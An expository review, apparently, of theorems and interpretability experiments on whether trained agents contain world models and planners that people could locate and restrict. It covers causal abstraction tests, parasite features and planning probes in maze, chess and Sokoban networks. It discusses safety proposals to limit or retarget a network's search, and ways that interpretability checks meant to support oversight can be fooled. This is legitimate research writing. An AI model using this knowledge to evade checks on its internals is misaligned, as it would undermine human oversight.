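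Cifuentes explains that the extension to partial observation is less impressive than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent has unlimited time. After choosing a button, the agent can wander at random until it happens to have made all its attempts, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. It needs to know the odds to choose the button, but it doesn't need to know how to find its way around. If the goals referred to what the agent can see, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

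Cifuentes's other, more useful improvement is to simplify the goals. Those in the original proof combine a huge number of alternatives, because, for example, 50 successes can occur in many different orders among 250 attempts. Cifuentes needs only two alternatives at a time, such as getting an outcome once or avoiding it several times in a row, so the theorem applies to agents with a much narrower range of abilities. If the outcome has probability P = 0.2, the probability of avoiding it seven times in a row is 0.21, and eight times, 0.17. A perfect agent would therefore choose avoiding it seven times over getting it once, but would not choose avoiding it eight times. From those two choices, an observer can work out that P lies between about 0.188 and 0.204. For agents that don't randomise and have a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than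 in the original bound.

The assumption that the agent does fairly well at every goal is still strong. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal can't keep its failure rate under any fixed bound below 1 if goals can be arbitrarily long. This can happen because small losses multiply. An agent that does 1% worse than the best at each of 230 repetitions has only about a tenth of the best chance of completing them all. The result doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix a maximum depth, but it makes their condition harder to meet at the depths where their bound is tight.

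Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They test the agent only on goals whose best success rate depends on that transition, and they derive a bound on the error for transitions that pass. For P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, their formula gives 0.032 at n = 51 and 0.021 at n = 501. Their bound never falls below 0.02, so the older bound is tighter for much longer goals. They expect the method to be useful because long tasks often depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. The published procedure takes the true probability of each transition as an input, so it can confirm that an agent understands a step that people already understand, but it can't reveal something that only the agent knows.

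*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst case with an average, in the spirit of Wentworth's selection theorems. An agent may randomise, and it may fail badly at some goals as long as its average failure rate over a specified family of bets is low. However, longer goals no longer bring the error bound down to zero. With an average failure rate of 0.1, for instance, the bound can't fall below 0.1.

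Nayebi's treatment of partial observation comes closer than Cifuentes's to what people mean by a model. He proves that an agent that bets well on what it will observe must keep histories distinct in its memory when they lead to clearly different futures. If two corridors look the same but only one ends at a staircase, the agent has to remember which one it entered. Tasks made up of separate blocks favour what Nayebi calls informational modularity. This is the closest any of these results comes to Mayer's separate parts, but it holds only for such tasks. It also concerns how information is divided, which may not give anyone a physical boundary to work on.

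Even a complete list of transition probabilities isn't enough to answer some questions. Suppose each of two drugs cures half of all patients, and a patient recovers after taking one of them. Nobody can tell from the cure rates whether this patient would have recovered on the other drug. Nayebi proves that success at these goals doesn't require an agent to know the answer, or to know which of two simultaneous events causes the other. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that agents must have causal knowledge, but it applies only to agents that can adapt to changes in the environment itself.

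### Information in a policy, and parts that someone can change

These proofs all show that anyone who can question the agent freely could reconstruct the environment from its answers. But Mayer needs something inside the agent that people can find and limit. An agent that is only a lookup table could give those answers without containing any such thing.

Suppose each row of the table gives the action to take for one goal and history. For the ten attempts at an outcome with probability 0.2, the rows for k = 0 and k = 1 contain "red" and the rows for k = 2 to k = 10 contain "green". The table meets the conditions of the theorem, and anyone can read off the probability from where red changes to green, but no row contains the number 0.2. To make the agent act as if the probability were 0.5, someone would have to change the rows for k = 2, 3 and 4, then find every other goal that the same transition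 affects.

The table has no planner either. Whoever filled it in did the planning, so there's no search depth to cap and no list of options to filter. Richens and colleagues explicitly say they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that it uses one to plan. Under their assumptions, the theorems support the half of Mayer's weaker claim that concerns world models. Evidence for planning has to come from experiments, such as those that found it in agents trained on the puzzle game Sokoban.

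The size of such a table is a good reason to expect real agents to have something more compact, although this argument isn't part of any of the proofs. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. Asking about each of them with 50 different values of k takes 100,000 rows for the first choice alone, and the agent needs more rows for everything it does afterwards. An agent with limited memory would do better to store the 2,000 probabilities and calculate its choices from them. But even a compact network could mix its knowledge of the environment with its habits of action.

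Developers may even choose to combine the policy and the world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes how a single system can serve as both by learning which situations, actions and results go together. It acts as a policy when asked what to do in a situation, and as a world model when asked what an action would lead to. Such a system has a world model, but changing the shared parts could alter both its predictions and its behaviour, and a developer might want to alter only one.

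Several safety proposals need an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans, and people may not be able to build one as good as the agent's. Richens and colleagues also suggest extracting the agent's model for this purpose, which can be done without seeing its weights. The same procedure works for every agent that meets the conditions, while a probe has to be trained for each network and perhaps retrained when the network changes. Probing has an advantage, though, if an agent knows a great deal but plans badly, because its knowledge may then show in its activations but not in its choices.

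Extraction also avoids Byrnes's problem of unlabelled entities, but only because the theorem assumes that the experimenters and the agent share a list of states. Extraction doesn't provide a way to intervene on the agent, because editing the extracted model changes only the experimenters' copy and leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The theorems don't specify how an agent works inside, so it matters whether different networks arrive at the same solution in practice. The best-studied example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Researchers found a network that does it using Fourier transforms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas, 2023) reported that networks trained on this task can learn different algorithms.

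Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The Clock, known from earlier work, adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the point halfway between 3 and 5 is in the direction of 4, and the point halfway between 9 and 11 is in the direction of 10. Both pairs add up to 8 (9 + 11 is 20, and 20 − 12 is 8), and 4 and 10 lie on the same line through the centre. A network can therefore get the answer from the line that contains the halfway point.

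This method has a weakness that the Clock doesn't share. The numbers 1 and 7 also add to 8, but they are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the face, which lies on every line. Networks compensate for this by using several circles with the numbers spaced differently. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could determine which algorithm it learned, and that some networks ran several in parallel.

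Someone who had decoded a Clock network might try to disable its addition by blocking the multiplication of sines and cosines. A Pizza network has no such step, although the two networks appear to do the same thing from the outside. This counts against the hope that one description of a solution is enough to intervene on any network that does the same task.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks all use the same algorithm and differ only at the level of neurons. On their account, each network combines several rough answers, each of which rules out some of the possible sums, until one remains. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders.

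The two findings are compatible if they belong to different levels of description, in Marr's sense. An intervention at the level of rough answers, such as removing one of them, could work in every network of this kind. But it would do less than an intervention designed for one algorithm, because it can't target anything that differs between algorithms. Mayer's approach works only if the abstract level is detailed enough for the constraint that someone wants to impose. Arithmetic on a circle is too simple a task to show whether the abstract level is detailed enough for planning.

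### Do models come to represent the world in the same way?

Nayebi's theory predicts that, if agents store no more than they need, any two whose failure rate approaches zero must draw the same distinctions among the situations that matter for their decisions. They may encode these distinctions differently, provided that one code can be translated into the other. The content of their memories therefore converges, but someone who edits a value in one agent would need the translation before making the same edit in the other.

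Experiments on larger networks have mostly compared which things different models treat as similar. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they become more alike in what they treat as similar, even if one learned from images and another from text. To test this, they found each item's closest neighbours in two models and counted how many neighbours the models shared. The agreement between vision and language models rose with the language model's ability, but reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score indicated weak agreement or strong agreement hidden by noise.

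Later evidence on convergence is mixed. Rishi Jha and colleagues showed in 2025 that they could translate one text model's representations into another's without any examples of the same text in both, which would be hard to do if the two had nothing in common. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that the usual measures of similarity rise with network size for purely statistical reasons. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared, but the agreement about close neighbours remained.

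Agreement between models about which concepts are near each other is still useful for finding a concept in a new model. If "knife" is near "fork" in every model, for example, one can look for "knife" near "fork". But this agreement doesn't reveal what a network computes with the concept, and a constraint on planning is about that computation.

In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks that produce identical output but differ in how easily people can change it. Each network drew a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from an open-ended process in which visitors to a website picked images they liked and bred new ones from them. The others learned to draw the same pictures through standard training. In the bred networks, changing one weight could alter a meaningful feature, such as how far the skull's mouth was open. In the trained networks, similar changes tended to distort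 the picture. Networks that draw one small picture are far from general intelligence, but the comparison shows that a network can contain all the information needed for its output without being easy to change in meaningful ways, a distinction that Mayer's bet doesn't make.

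## Testing whether a structural description is true of a network

To test whether a trained network contains a planner, or any other part, researchers check for causal abstraction. They change an intermediate value in the proposed algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and see whether the effects match. Correct outputs alone aren't enough evidence, because different algorithms for the same task can give the same answers.

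### Swapping one intermediate value

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One algorithm first computes x + y and then adds z. Another first computes y + z and then adds x. Both give 6 for the input (1, 2, 3), called the base, and 16 for the input (4, 5, 7), called the source.

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the algorithm on the base but replaces one intermediate value with its value from the source. For the first algorithm, the source value is 4 + 5 = 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. For the rival, the source value is 5 + 7 = 12, so the output becomes 1 + 12 = 13.

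The researcher then uses activation patching to make the same swap at the place in the network that supposedly stores the value. An answer of 12 supports the first algorithm and 13 supports the rival. If the network still answers 6, the copied activations made no difference, and if it answers 16, they probably carried the whole sum. Some pairs of inputs don't distinguish the two algorithms. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, for example, both give 12.

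Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair as a success only if the outputs match for every variable in the algorithm. The score has to be compared with chance, which is 50% for evenly split yes-or-no answers.

Even a perfect score can mislead, because a network that stores x, y and z separately and adds all three in one step would pass as both algorithms. Copying the source's x and y together gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and copying y and z together gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13. A researcher could still make the network behave as if x + y were 9 by setting x to 9 and y to 0, but couldn't block the sum x + y, because the network doesn't store it.

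### When a value is spread over several neurons

To run the test, the researcher has to specify which activations correspond to x + y. The function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables is called the alignment map (unrelated to aligning AI with human values). It is rarely as simple as one neuron per variable.

For example, suppose neuron A holds (x + y) − 2z, neuron B holds 2(x + y) + z, and the network's answer is (3B − A)/5. For the base input, A and B are −3 and 9, so the answer is 6. For the source input, they are −5 and 25, so the answer is 16. Copying only A from the source into the base run gives 6.4, and copying only B gives 15.6, but the first algorithm predicts 12. The network holds x + y only in the combination (A + 2B)/5. If the researcher changes that combination from 3 to 9 and leaves z alone, A and B become 3 and 21, and the answer is 12.

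Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to find such combinations automatically. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, copies a chosen number of those coordinates from the source into the base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation, not the network or the algorithm, until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs they didn't use to find the rotation.

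### A map that can fit anything

A rotation is a linear function, so the search assumes that networks store their variables as directions in the space of activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any function that can be reversed. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs it, given five assumptions:

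- The possible inputs can form a list, even an infinite one, as all strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The result covers swaps of values that arise from actual inputs, which are the ones researchers use in practice.

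The proof works because the map can do the algorithm's computation itself. The activations identify the input, so the map can in effect recover that input, compute the algorithm's output after a swap, and select activations that make the network produce the same output. If the output should be 12, for example, the map can select the activations for (2, 3, 7), regardless of how the network adds those numbers. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from limited data.

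In their experiments, however, they often found one. One small network was given four vectors and had to decide whether "the first equals the second" and "the third equals the fourth" were both true or both false. With linear maps, an algorithm that computes both comparisons fitted the third layer much worse than earlier layers, which seems to show where the network stores the comparisons. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex map even scored over 80% on a network with random weights. But an algorithm that copies the first vector scored about 50% with every type of map, probably because the non-linear ones were too small.

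The second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues found non-linear maps that scored 100% even on randomly initialised models, which couldn't do the task. The theorem assumes a network that gives the right answers, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

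Simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most complex map scored close to 100% at every stage, but maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. This suggests that training makes the variable easy to read, and that a linear map is a reasonable way to look for it. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't formally justify it. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

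The false fit became clear when the test sentences used people's names that didn't occur in the sentences used to find the map. Even complex maps then failed on the random model. On the trained model, a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear one did reasonably well. This is a good reason to test every map on inputs that differ from the ones used to find it.

It is harder to tell which of two algorithms a working network uses. For three yes-or-no facts a, b and c, "(a and b) or (b and c)" always has the same answer as "b and (a or c)". Sutter and colleagues trained a network to keep the intermediate results of the first formula in specified neurons, so they knew which algorithm it used. With linear maps, the first formula scored 100% and the second about 75%. With non-linear maps, the two scored almost the same. When they trained a network on the second formula instead, the first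 scored about 65% with linear maps, and both scored 100% with non-linear maps. The test inputs were new but of the same kind as before, so testing on new inputs wasn't enough to reveal the wrong algorithm.

Restricting the test to linear maps would avoid these failures, but networks don't seem to store everything linearly. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. So a simple map may miss a variable that the network uses, but a more complex one may supply a variable that the network lacks. This is called the non-linear representation dilemma, and nobody has a principled rule for how complex the map should be. Researchers debated the same question about probes and never settled it.

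### Many descriptions of one network

Two networks can solve the same problem differently, as the Clock and Pizza networks do. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found that many descriptions can also fit a single network, even if each variable in a description corresponds to particular neurons.

They chose networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

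Méloux and colleagues tested two research strategies on this network. The first is to find a circuit that does the task by itself and then work out what its neurons compute. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, the neurons in a circuit could be consistently interpreted as logical operations in 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations across the 85 circuits. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it passes the interchange test. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each.

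Together that makes 45,702 descriptions but fewer algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues also count two descriptions as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different neurons. Where each step happens matters as much as the algorithm to someone who wants to intervene, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know how the network computes XOR.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their part of the computation. Training a small network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of descriptions, at least up to four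 operations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. A large language model has to fit many tasks into its weights, which is some reason to expect fewer rival descriptions for each task, though nobody could count them.

Méloux and colleagues point out that preferring the simplest description doesn't solve the problem, because an entirely different algorithm may need only one more neuron. They also consider whether a description has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Descriptions of a network could be similarly interchangeable if the goal is only to predict and control its behaviour. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the two formulations agree about every experiment, while two descriptions of a network may agree only about the changes that someone has tested.

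### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps, like the unrestricted maps in the theorem, can mislead.

Their main example is an absurd rule of grammar. In English, the verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural ("the key is", "the keys are"), and a later pronoun depends on the subject's gender ("he" or "she"). Suppose someone proposes that a language model uses gender to choose the verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". No competent model does this, so the proposal should fail the test.

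To see how it can pass, suppose we add one neuron to a normal model. The neuron is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and no other part of the model uses its output, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose the model also has a direction for grammatical number, and chooses a plural verb if the value along that direction is above zero. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so both have the same value, say −0.5.

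An alignment map can treat the sum of gender and number as one variable. That sum is −1.5 for the man and +0.5 for the woman. Swapping the woman's value into the sentence about the man raises the sum by 2, and a rotation splits the increase equally between the two directions. Gender goes from −1 to 0, which has no effect, and number goes from −0.5 to +0.5, which makes the verb plural. The intervention has used gender to change the verb, although the model doesn't use gender to choose verbs.

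Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They proved that a linear map can combine two such directions whenever the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the variation within each group. A similar theorem holds for rotations alone, under stricter conditions.

In a trained Pythia model with a billion weights and no added neuron, rotations had some success at making gender control the verb. A slightly more flexible map, with a general linear function applied to two of the rotated coordinates, had a strong effect. Sutter and colleagues then moved the model's state to many points in that two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. The sentences separated by gender along one diagonal, while the verb changed along the other. For actual singular-plural agreement,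 in contrast, the sentences already lay in the regions that produced their own verbs.

The second case is more worrying because the proposed description was plausible, unlike the grammar rule, which the model doesn't follow in ordinary use. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. An interpretability benchmark had proposed that such a model might keep a variable for carrying the one. The variable would be on for 27 + 64 = 91, where the units add up to more than 9, and off for 18 + 11 = 29. If the model has this variable, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should make the model answer 81.

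A search limited to rotations didn't find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map picked out something that controlled the tens digit as predicted. Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map used. Accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. So the model hardly needs the supposed carry variable to add correctly. This isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. But the same method could also make the difference between carrying and not carrying change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible account of addition would predict.

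Researchers had already argued about a similar case. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described interventions that work by activating a normally dormant pathway, and called them interpretability illusions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't wrong just because it uses a direction that the rest of the network ignores. The problem with parasite features doesn't depend on that dispute. The model may use both directions for other purposes, so it is a mistake to treat them as one variable.

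### Finding where a description holds

A description that is wrong in general may still hold for some inputs. A description with 78% accuracy, for example, might fail at random, or it might be reliable for one kind of input and useless for another. Li and colleagues developed a way to tell these two cases apart.

The researchers start with inputs that the model gets right and find a promising alignment map. They then test pairs of inputs by swapping from each into the other, and look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs pass. To guard against just picking out the successes, they train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

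Their main illustration is a small GPT-2 model that they trained to evaluate "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are simple comparisons between symbols, each true half the time. They first looked for the final answer at an early point in the model and found a place with an accuracy of about 0.78. This worked mostly on inputs where "a and b" was false. For those inputs, the final answer equals c, so a place that stores only c looks as if it stores the answer.

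A calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the place stores c, and the three comparisons are independent. A swap then goes wrong only if c is false in the source and "a and b" has different values in the two inputs. The probability is 1/2 × 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or about 0.19, so the accuracy should be about 0.81, close to what Li and colleagues measured.

They then added "a and b" to the description as a variable and searched again. A partial match for this new variable showed that "a" was also missing, and they eventually recovered the whole formula. So a failed test can show how to improve a description, which an average score can't do. The method can also show how far a description's explanation extends. But it tests swaps through whatever map the researcher supplies, and a parasite feature could work just as consistently.

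### Testing the tests

Nobody knows the right description of a trained network in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a test's result is correct. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) therefore compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems whose correct descriptions were already known. The systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, several electronic circuits, and a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that a compiler had built from a written program. For each system, the researchers also made descriptions that were wrong in a specific way.

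Measures that only compare outputs, or that check what information a system contains, didn't reliably separate right descriptions from wrong ones. Measures based on interventions did better, but interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of six faults that Méloux and colleagues had designed to be hard to detect. That measure checks whether the final outputs agree, so it can miss a mistake about the intermediate steps.

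Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, caught all six faults. It changes the variables in the description, makes matching changes in the system, and averages the difference between the results. It also adds noise to the parts of the system that the description leaves out, which should have no effect if those parts don't matter. Versions of the measure without this check missed two faults. The check might also show that the supposed carry variable in Llama is spurious, since the carrying seems to happen elsewhere, but Méloux and colleagues didn't test this.

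For most systems, thirty changes were enough to detect a bad description. The number needed depends mainly on how often the description is wrong. In one experiment, the compiled transformer ranked a list of numbers, and the false description was wrong only if the first number was the smallest. Méloux and colleagues needed about 2.5 changes for each number in the list to detect the error 95% of the time, or about 38 for a list of 15. An error that occurs in one case in a million would take millions of random changes to find, so random testing is a poor way to check a description that has to hold in rare emergencies.

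The same people designed the benchmark and the winning measure, and only one of the benchmark's ten systems is a neural network. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure can't rule out a contrived alignment map. It evaluates a description together with a map, so someone still has to decide which maps are acceptable.

### What a passed test licenses

Swapping the supposed carry variable in Llama turns 91 into 81, as the researcher intended. The variable is therefore a point of intervention, at least for sums like those in the test, even though the description that led to it is probably wrong. Passing the test justifies predictions about similar changes on similar inputs, but not the conclusion that the network relies on the variable or would lose an ability without it.

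Mayer's limits on reasoning depend on that further conclusion. Suppose researchers find a value in a game-playing network that seems to record how far ahead it plans. When they copy this value from a run with short plans into another run, the network plays short-sightedly. If the value is a parasite feature, the swap has changed the choice of move directly, and the planning continues elsewhere in the network. Holding the value low might work in every test and then fail in a position where the network's plan influences the move more than the low value does. The researchers would need to show that long plans disappear when they remove the value, and that no other part of the network can restore them.

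A failed test can also mislead. The search using rotations found no carry variable in Llama, but Llama may still store one non-linearly. A failure with one type of map counts against the description only to the extent that we have independent reason to expect the network to store its variables in a form that type of map can find.

The best evidence for a structural description would come from a simple map fixed before the final test. The map should fit the trained network on unfamiliar inputs, and fit random networks and rival algorithms much worse. The variables should also be necessary to the network. These checks address the particular ways in which false descriptions have passed tests, but they don't establish that a description is the only correct one.

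## Experiments on planning inside networks trained on games and puzzles

If researchers found a planner inside a trained network, Mayer would limit it so that it could do little harm even if its goals were wrong. John Wentworth would instead give it the right goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he proposes to find the network's concept of whatever people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then find its general search process and rewire the search to work towards that concept. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

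The proposal assumes that the network has concepts corresponding to human ones, and that its search can accept a new goal. Wentworth grants that either assumption could fail. Someone would also have to choose that goal, and he thinks a slightly wrong choice could be disastrous with a superintelligent system. *The pointer resolution problem* adds that the network might have the right concept only in a very fuzzy form.

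Commenters mostly doubted the assumption about search. A search that works for any goal is slow, and training favours fast methods, so a network may learn shortcuts that suit only the goal it was trained on. One commenter's example was Stockfish, a chess engine that speeds up its search with specialised ways of judging positions. If its goal were changed from winning to collecting as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but those judgements would be useless. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a helpful estimate whichever point one wants to reach. Another commenter argued that if a network generates ten plans and picks the best, most of the work is in generating the ten, and changing how it picks may not help.

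Games and puzzles are good for testing these ideas because people know the rules and have some notion of what a plan would look like.

### A maze network with a movable target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that moves through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the corner instead.

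Mini and colleagues could predict whether the network would go to the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, using three distances in the maze. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. One of the three was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the square where the two routes part, which helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps. A planner that compared routes by length would not use the straight-line distance, so this looks more like an attraction to nearby cheese.

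About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 × 16 activations that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, the researchers saw high activations at the position of the cheese. They checked this with activation patching on 200 mazes, replacing the activations in the 11 channels with those from a run on another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the position of the cheese, but also some other information.

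The researchers then set one activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, as if the cheese were at the corresponding spot in the maze. The network often went there instead of to the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, marked each reachable square in turn, and calculated the average probability per step that the network would take the direct path to it. On mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the network would follow a ten-step path exactly less than 3% of the time, though it might still arrive by a less direct route. It was harder to steer to squares far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also represent the cheese's location in ways the researchers hadn't found.

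They also tried activation steering, which means adding a vector to a network's activations while it runs. One vector was the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked only when they added it. If the vectors had been settings for how strongly the network pursues each goal, adding and subtracting them should both have had an effect.

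This experiment found a target inside the network that people can move, but it did not show that the network searches for a route. A network that moves towards whatever is marked as cheese would respond to the edits in much the same way as one that compares routes.

### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network alone chooses a move after a single pass over the position, and is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

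The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the chessboard's 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that if the network considers a future move, the activations for the square where the piece would land will contain information about that move. They tested this on puzzles in which only one first move wins, usually because of what the player can do after the opponent's reply. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version didn't, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

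For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly so that a different move was best, then copied activations from the altered position one square at a time. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the square where the player's second move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those on the most influential of the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle would, on average, have reduced 50% only to about 37%. A probe also correctly identified where the second move would land in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights.

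One ablation by Jenner and colleagues resembles a limit on planning depth. Some of the network's attention heads, which pass information between squares, follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that would make the player's second move and blocked only the information they passed on about its landing square. The network could still consider the move, but not what the piece would do from its new position. In 60% of puzzles, this was enough to lower a 50% probability for the correct first move to 18% or less. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information about a random square instead, made little difference.

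Nobody could leave this block on as a safety measure, because the researchers took the square and the piece from the puzzle's known solution. In a new position, they would have to find the plan before they could block it. A probe might find it, but they had tested theirs only on puzzles of this kind. They also measured how much worse the network became at finding the best move. A useful limit on planning depth would have to leave the network competent at everything that doesn't need a long plan.

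The results also depend on which puzzles were selected. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first piece landed, often by capturing it, compared with 47% of puzzles before the selection. The results were weaker for the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternatives.

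A later study of the same network, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it processes several possible sequences of moves, although this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles or works normally but doesn't influence the move. It concluded that learned priors, or habits from training, override the look-ahead. This is a problem for retargeting because such habits could also override a new goal, even one installed correctly in the search.

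### Reading a plan in Sokoban

The most complete evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by trial and error, without giving it a world model or a search program. It rivalled systems that had both, and it solved more levels when it had to stand still for a few steps before its first move. This suggested that the network was planning, but a good set of shortcuts might have produced the same behaviour.

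Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design and studied its internal workings. They would count it as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted under the influence of those evaluations. The network is recurrent and has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the 8 × 8 board. Before each move, it makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers.

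The researchers guessed that the network stores its plan square by square. For each square, they asked in which direction a box will next leave it (up, down, left, right or never) and from which direction, if any, the player will next step onto it. The answers depend on the network's later moves, so the researchers recorded it playing 3,000 levels and trained probes to predict the answers from the activations at each square.

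A probe that reads the activations at one square has only 160 adjustable values, 32 for each of the five answers, so it can hardly solve the puzzle by itself. It still did far better than a probe that read the board instead. Letting it read the neighbouring squares as well barely helped, which suggests that the information about each square is stored there. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

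Drawing the arrows after every tick shows how a plan develops. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. In some levels, two boxes first have routes to the same target, and a few ticks later one has a route to a different target. In others, a longer route replaces one through a corridor where the player couldn't get behind the box to push it.

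They also designed levels that punish short-sighted play. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The network solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed three extra steps of standing still to do as well when the corridor was 14 squares long. A search that spreads from the far end would need more time for a longer corridor, but a learned reaction to how the entrance looks would not.

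### Overwriting the plan

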